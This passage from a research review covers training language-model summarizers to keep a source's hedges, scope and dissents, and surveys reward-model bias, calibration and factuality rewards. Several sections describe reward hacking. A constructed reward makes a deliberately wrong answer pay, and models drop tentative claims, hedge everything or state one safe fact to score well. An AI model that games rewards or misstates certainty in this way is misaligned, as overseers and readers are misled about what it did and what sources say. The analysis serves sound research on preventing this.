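The checker performs equally well in both rows, but in the second row a lawyer would find nothing wrong with seven out of ten flagged holdings and might stop reading the warnings.

Liu and colleagues could compare detection rates for planted misrepresentations and ones that models produced themselves, because their set contains both. This would show which kind the checkers miss more often.

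## Training models to preserve certainty, scope and counter-arguments

A checker can flag a lost qualification only after a model has written the summary, whereas training could make the loss less likely. Researchers have trained models to express their own uncertainty and to write summaries with fewer factual errors. But no published study appears to test training a summarizer to keep its source's hedges or scope. It is less clear whether anyone has tried this for dissents.

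### The model's uncertainty and the source's

Most research on uncertainty in language models aims to make a model hedge when it is unsure of its own answer. A model that does this well is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. A summarizer must instead convey the doubt expressed in the source, whatever the model has learned about the subject.

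The two aims can conflict, as these invented cases show.

| Source | What the model has learned elsewhere | Wording that fits the model's own view | Wording that fits the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug may reduce admissions. | Later trials confirmed the effect. | The drug reduces admissions. | The drug may reduce admissions. |
| The diet cures insomnia. | Other studies found no effect. | The diet probably doesn't cure insomnia. | According to the paper, the diet cures insomnia. |

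A reader may want to know about later trials, but a summary should keep comments on them separate from what the paper reports. Training a model to judge more accurately how likely a finding is to be true could therefore fail to stop it from dropping the paper's hedges, or even make it drop more of them.

### Fine-tuning, preferences and reward models

Developers first train a base model to predict the next word in a large amount of text. They then usually apply supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. If the example summaries drop hedges, the model learns to drop them too.

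Preference training uses comparisons instead of examples. People or other models choose the better of two answers to the same request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a reward model to score answers. The language model then writes many answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the compared pairs, without a reward model.

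Training of this kind could turn a slight human preference for confident answers into a habit of the model.

### Evidence that preference training discourages hedges

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested models from 2023 and looked for the source of the models' overconfidence. They gave an open reward model questions about capital cities, paired with answers that began in different ways.

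| Opening | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "It's" | 4.03 |
| Strengthened | "I'm 100% certain it's" | 0.82 |
| Hedged | "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | −1.86 |

The reward model scored the plain opening much higher than the one that stressed certainty, and it scored expressions of doubt lowest. It therefore penalised any comment on certainty, rather than simply favouring confidence. Readers, however, treat a plain statement as a confident one. In a separate experiment, people relied on plain and strengthened answers about 90% of the time, and chose to look up about 90% of the hedged ones.

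The pattern was much weaker in the human choices used to train the reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Strengthening phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, people chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones.

Zhou and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. When answering multiple-choice questions, base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families used more hedges than strengthening phrases, while versions trained with RLHF used more strengthening phrases than hedges. A GPT-3 version with only supervised fine-tuning still favoured hedges, which suggests that RLHF caused the change, although successive versions of a commercial model can also differ in other ways.

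Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, repeated this kind of test on five reward models, including the one Zhou's team had used and the leader of a major reward model ranking. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. A good reward model should then rank the possible answers in this order:

correct ≥ correct with a hedge ≥ wrong with a hedge ≥ wrong

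All five reward models made the mistake of scoring plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer had a hedge and the wrong one did not, the models' accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6%. Newer reward models therefore still penalize hedging.

Fein and colleagues could reduce the penalty without retraining. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, *h*. They averaged these lists for hedged answers and for plain ones, and took the difference as the direction *p* that represents hedging, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from each answer before the model scored it:

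h′ = h − (p · h) p

For example, if h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). After the correction, each model preferred plain answers on the questions it could answer and hedged answers on those it got wrong. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

For summaries, this correction would be only a partial fix. It reduces a general penalty for hedging, but it doesn't train the reward model to score a hedge that matches the source above one the summarizer added.

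### Why the cause remains open for summaries

The hedges in these experiments express an assistant's uncertainty about its own answer. Someone who asks for a capital city has good reason to prefer "Nouakchott" to "I'm not sure, maybe Nouakchott", but might well want a summary of a medical paper to keep the word "may". Belem and colleagues cite the work on preference training as a possible explanation for the inflated certainty in their own results, but note that it doesn't examine rewriting and so can't establish the cause.

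Zhou and colleagues analysed four preference collections, one of which consists of choices between summaries. But they report only combined figures, and a count of hedges would not show whether a rejected summary had copied a hedge from its source or invented one. The collection is public, so researchers could check this.

In the certainty tests of 2026, GPT-5.4 made findings in news sentences sound less certain twice as often as it made them sound more certain. This would be hard to explain if preference training always pushed models towards confident wording.

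Pressure to be brief is a rival cause. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, with a penalty for long answers:

Reward = score from the reward model − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

Tokens are words or word fragments, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table compares training without the penalty to training with the strongest penalty.

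| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

With the length penalty, the model became more confident as it became less accurate. The same training without the penalty left its confidence and accuracy unchanged, even though the reward model was one of the five that Fein and colleagues had found to penalize hedges. A biased reward model therefore does not automatically produce a more confident language model.

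This doesn't rule out preference training as a cause. The developer had already trained the model further after pretraining, which may have removed most of the hedges that the new reward could discourage. Stated confidence in a trivia answer is also a poor proxy for the wording of a summary. But summaries nearly always have to be short, and hedges take up space. Belem and colleagues found that length explained part, but not all, of the rise in certainty.

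Training stages before RLHF may contribute too. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models express doubt, looks for biases in pretraining text and four collections of fine-tuning examples, as well as in RLHF.

A direct test would have versions of one model from each stage of its training summarize the same papers. If certainty rose only after preference training, with summary length held constant, the case that preference training causes the increase would be much stronger.

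### Methods for a model's own uncertainty

*Linguistic calibration* trains a model to state its confidence in a way that helps readers make good predictions. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), the model writes a passage with statements of confidence, and a simulated reader uses it to estimate the probability of answers to related questions. The reward is higher when those estimates are well calibrated and accurate. Although the training used simulated readers to stay affordable, human readers' forecasts improved too. The gains carried over to science questions and biographies, which the training had not covered.

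A reward based on readers' forecasts would be attractive for summaries, because a reader of "may reduce" should end up with about the same expectation as a reader of the full paper. Linguistic calibration scores forecasts against the true answer to the question, so a reward for summaries would have to compare them with the belief that the source supports instead.

*LoGU* (2024) deals with long answers that mix solid and doubtful claims. The method breaks each answer into small claims, rewrites the doubtful ones to express uncertainty, and reassembles the text. The model learns from these examples by supervised fine-tuning, then from pairs of better and worse answers by DPO. On three sets of factual questions, this training improved accuracy and led the model to express doubt in more appropriate places. The paper leaves summarization to future work. Its method treats uncertainty as either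 present or absent, so it can't distinguish "may" from "probably".

A simpler method adds hedges to a model's own answers, based on how consistently the model gives the same answer, and then fine-tunes the model on the hedged answers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes two versions, one that puts the hedge after the answer and one that includes it within the answer. Both are meant to leave what the answer claims unchanged. That constraint would suit summaries, where a hedge should change only how firmly a claim is stated.

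*MetaFaith* (2025) uses prompts rather than training to make the decisiveness of a model's wording better match its internal uncertainty. This improved the match by up to 61%. Human raters preferred its answers to those from a basic request for uncertainty in 83% of comparisons, counting only outright wins.

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt that tells an editing model to polish a draft while keeping the confidence of every sentence the same. The draft's hedges express a model's uncertainty about its own answer, but a summarizer could be given the same instruction for a paper's hedges.

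*Towards Agents That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) trained a model to summarize structured data, including cancer data, and rewarded it for low uncertainty about its claims. The reward has no term for findings that the source itself leaves open, so it did not train the model to keep the source's hedges. It did make the summaries much more accurate. Without the reward, only 27% of claims were correct. When the reward was applied from the start, 64% were correct, but the summaries were shallow and at most 30% of claims were useful. With the best schedule for introducing the reward, 90% of claims were correct on one dataset and 94% on the other, and 78% and 43% were useful, respectively.

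Rewards for confidence can also backfire. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that badly designed ones made models less accurate, mostly on hard questions. A constructed example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer, plus up to *w* points for stating a confidence *c* close to the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

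Reward = y + w × (1 − (c − y)²)

If a model answers honestly and has probability *p* of being right, its best stated confidence is c = p, which gives an expected reward of p + w × (1 − p(1 − p)). It could instead give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence and receive *w* every time. The deliberate error has the higher expected reward when w > 1 / (1 − p). That threshold is 5 for an easy question with p = 0.8 and 1.25 for a hard one with p = 0.2.

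### Rewards for factual summaries

*Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (Zhang, Merck and colleagues, 2019) was the first attempt to train a summarizer directly for factual correctness, and it came close to including hedges. It used about 270,000 chest X-ray reports from two hospital systems. The model had to turn a radiologist's detailed findings into the short summary at the end of the report.

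The training had three steps:

1. A rule-based program read the radiologist's summary and the model's summary, and recorded whether each reported certain conditions, such as pneumonia.
2. The factual score was the share of conditions on which the two summaries agreed.
3. Reinforcement learning rewarded a weighted sum of this score and the word overlap with the radiologist's summary.

The table gives F1 scores for the reported conditions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

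| Training | Stanford | Rhode Island |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.9 | 69.3 |
| Reward for word overlap | 63.2 | 73.3 |
| Reward for facts | 65.9 | 75.4 |
| Both rewards | 64.5 | 74.8 |

Two radiologists compared 50 summaries from the model trained with both rewards to the standard model's summaries. They rated the new model's summaries as more correct and complete in 31% of comparisons, less so in 14%, and tied in the rest. Both models are far smaller and less capable than those of December 2026, so the method matters more than the scores.

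The program that labeled the summaries could mark a condition as present, absent or uncertain, but Zhang and colleagues merged "uncertain" with "present" for simplicity. A summary that changed "pneumonia is likely" to "pneumonia" therefore lost no points. If they had kept the labels separate, that change would have made one of the nine conditions scored in the Stanford reports count as wrong, lowering the factual score by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. They note that the score could account for uncertainty, but they did not test this.

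Even with a separate label, the reward would have taught the model to drop any hedge that the radiologist's own summary had dropped.

Newer methods use broader measures of factual consistency. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) uses several automatic metrics to decide which of two summaries is more accurate, then applies DPO. For source *x*, preferred summary *y₁* and rejected summary *y₂*, training increases the average of:

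log σ(β × (f(x, y₁) − f(x, y₂)))

Here *f* is the log-probability the model assigns to a summary, β controls how strongly the pairs affect the model, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The expression rises as the preferred summary becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

Combining metrics helps only when they make different mistakes. If every metric treats "may reduce" and "reduces" as equivalent, summaries are ranked by other differences, and the model may learn to keep or drop the hedge by accident. To preserve certainty, developers could add pairs of summaries that differ only in a hedge and label the version that matches the source as better.

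*Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the specific spans of a summary that the source doesn't support to give the model more precise feedback. This could help with hedges, because the error is often a single word. But annotators would have to mark "reduces" as an error when the source says "may reduce", and they might not do so if they focus on invented content, as is usual.

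Published gains from factuality training may also be hard to reproduce. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reran one reinforcement learning method on a smaller budget. The share of correct claims rose by 1.1 percentage points in biographies and 2.8 points in answers to general requests, roughly a tenth of the original gains. The answers also became less detailed. The smaller budget may explain the smaller gains, but anyone adding a certainty term to such a method should expect less improvement than the original papers report.

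### Training with the structure of an argument

A different approach is to label the role each sentence plays in an argument. In *ArgLegalSumm* (2022), Elaraby and Litman marked which sentences in court opinions state an issue, a reason or a conclusion. They then fine-tuned summarizers on the marked text so that the models could learn to keep these parts in the summary.

A year later, Elaraby and colleagues added a selection step, called reranking, in *Towards Argument-Aware Abstractive Summarization of Long Legal Opinions with Summary Reranking* (2023). The system writes several candidate summaries, compares the argument roles in each with those in the opinion, and returns the best match. Reranking doesn't change the model, so developers can use it with any summarizer that can produce several candidates.

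Both methods address omissions, which were far more common than misstatements in the later ARC tests on summaries of legal opinions. Neither method has a role for a dissent or for a condition on the ruling. A reason also counts as a single argument even when it contains its own limit, so a summary could include the reason and still omit the limit.

Extending the set of roles looks feasible. In US Supreme Court rulings, separate opinions have their own headings, so labelling a dissent would take little work. Conditions and limits on scope would be harder to label, because they are often subordinate clauses inside a reason or a conclusion.

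### The nearest methods for a source's hedges

*UR²-MLLM* (2026) trains a model to write X-ray reports that are tentative where the radiologist was. A program first finds the uncertain sentences in existing reports. The model learns to locate the regions those sentences describe on the X-ray, then learns from reports rewritten to include words such as "may", "likely" or "suggests". Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it partly for connecting its statements to the right regions.

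This is the closest match among trained methods, but the task isn't summarization. The model has to estimate uncertainty from an image, while a summarizer is given text that already contains the hedge. The rewriting step accepts any word from a single list that includes both "possible" and "probable", so a summarizer trained this way could keep a hedge but change how much doubt it expresses.

Others have proposed training models directly but have not tested it. Belem and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on rewrites that preserve certainty, or using preference training and reinforcement learning to penalize changes in certainty. Du and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on their collection of clinical documents, or using a reward that takes uncertainty into account. The labels in that collection would need fixing first. Some are wrong, and none covers a condition that is definitely present, so a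 model trained on them could learn to preserve doubt but not firm diagnoses.

### A constructed reward

To see what such training would involve, consider a reward that adds a penalty for changed certainty to a score for coverage. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested it as a training method:

Reward = coverage − w × |change in certainty|

Coverage runs from 0 to 1. The developer could measure the change in certainty on the scale that Belem and colleagues used, where 1 means the summary sounds slightly more certain than its source, 2 means clearly more certain, and negative numbers mean less certain. The vertical bars remove the sign, so the formula penalizes added doubt as much as added confidence. The weight *w* sets how much coverage the developer would give up to avoid a change in certainty.

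| Summary | Coverage | Change in certainty | Reward | Reward if w = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 − w | 0.70 |
| B | 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Summary B scores higher than summary A when 0.74 > 0.80 − *w*, or when *w* is greater than 0.06. At lower weights, training would favour A, which includes more of the paper but overstates it. If A sounded *clearly* more certain, its change would be 2 and B would score higher at any weight above 0.03.

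A very large weight can instead teach the model to leave out tentative findings, because omitting them avoids the penalty for misreporting them. Suppose the source makes five equally important claims, the penalty averages the changes over all five, and a missing claim counts as no change. Leaving out one claim lowers the score by 0.20 through lost coverage, while including it in a clearly overstated form lowers the score by *w* × 2/5. Once *w* exceeds 0.5, the model scores higher by leaving out any claim it would otherwise clearly overstate.

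Real training has produced similar shortcuts. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that training with one reward for clinical facts improved only that reward's score and led to very short reports. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026), which tests explanations of motor races, a model can get a perfect precision score by stating one safe fact. The paper's remedy is to measure coverage, meaning how many of the important facts the explanation includes. For summaries, this measure will protect the null result, the dissent and the limits on scope only if they are on the list of important facts.

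### Hedging everything

A model could also earn the reward by hedging every claim if the penalty applied only to increases in certainty, because it would not penalize added doubt. Using the absolute value of the change in certainty prevents this, but only if the training compares claims one by one. If the whole summary gets a single score, an overstated result and an understated one could cancel out.

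The choice of training texts can bring the gap back. Suppose a paper makes four hedged claims and one firm one, and that changing a claim from hedged to firm, or from firm to hedged, counts as a change of 2.

| What the model does | Average change, 4 hedged and 1 firm | Average change, equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges every claim | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| States every claim firmly | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Follows the source | 0 | 0 |

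When most sources are hedged, a model that starts by stating everything firmly can remove three quarters of its penalty by hedging everything, without learning to use the source. This doesn't reduce the penalty when hedged and firm claims are equally common, so developers should balance the training texts and report increases and decreases in certainty separately. The benchmark by Du and colleagues already has a separate rate for added doubt, which would catch some of this behaviour.

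*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) deals with the same trick in image captions. Its training allows a caption a certain number of vague phrases and reduces the reward for any beyond that:

New reward = reward × exp(−k × max(0, n − q))

Here *n* is the number of vague phrases, *q* is the number allowed without penalty, and *k* sets how severe the penalty is. With *k* = 0.2 and *q* = 2, a caption with seven vague phrases keeps 37% of its reward. Longer captions are allowed more vague phrases.

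The number of hedges a summary is allowed should depend on the hedges in the claims it covers, not on its length. A short summary of a very tentative paper may need a hedge in every sentence, while a long summary of a firm ruling may need none. Counting hedging words is also risky in law, where "may" can give permission rather than express doubt, as in "the company may resume work".

Even a perfect count of hedges would not show whether each one belongs where the model put it. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) points out that an added qualification can correct an overclaim, preserve a real limitation or introduce a doubt that the source doesn't raise. Readers can distinguish these cases only by comparing the text with the source.

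The automated judge that supplies the reward is another weak point, because training reinforces whatever it scores highly, including summaries it has misread. If the judge that misread the Nova Scotia custody summaries supplied the reward, training would make the kind of passages that misled it more common. People, or at least a different automated judge, should therefore evaluate the finished model.

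Lamparth and colleagues add that a test on existing texts can't show whether a correction has worked, because the trained model may write in ways that don't appear in those texts. They recommend measuring the model's new outputs, including features other than the one the correction targets. For a certainty penalty, those features should include length, scope and the share of null results kept in the summaries. A useful experiment would be to train the same model with and without the penalty, have both versions summarize new papers and rulings at the same length, and ask readers who know the sources to look for lost qualifications and invented doubts.
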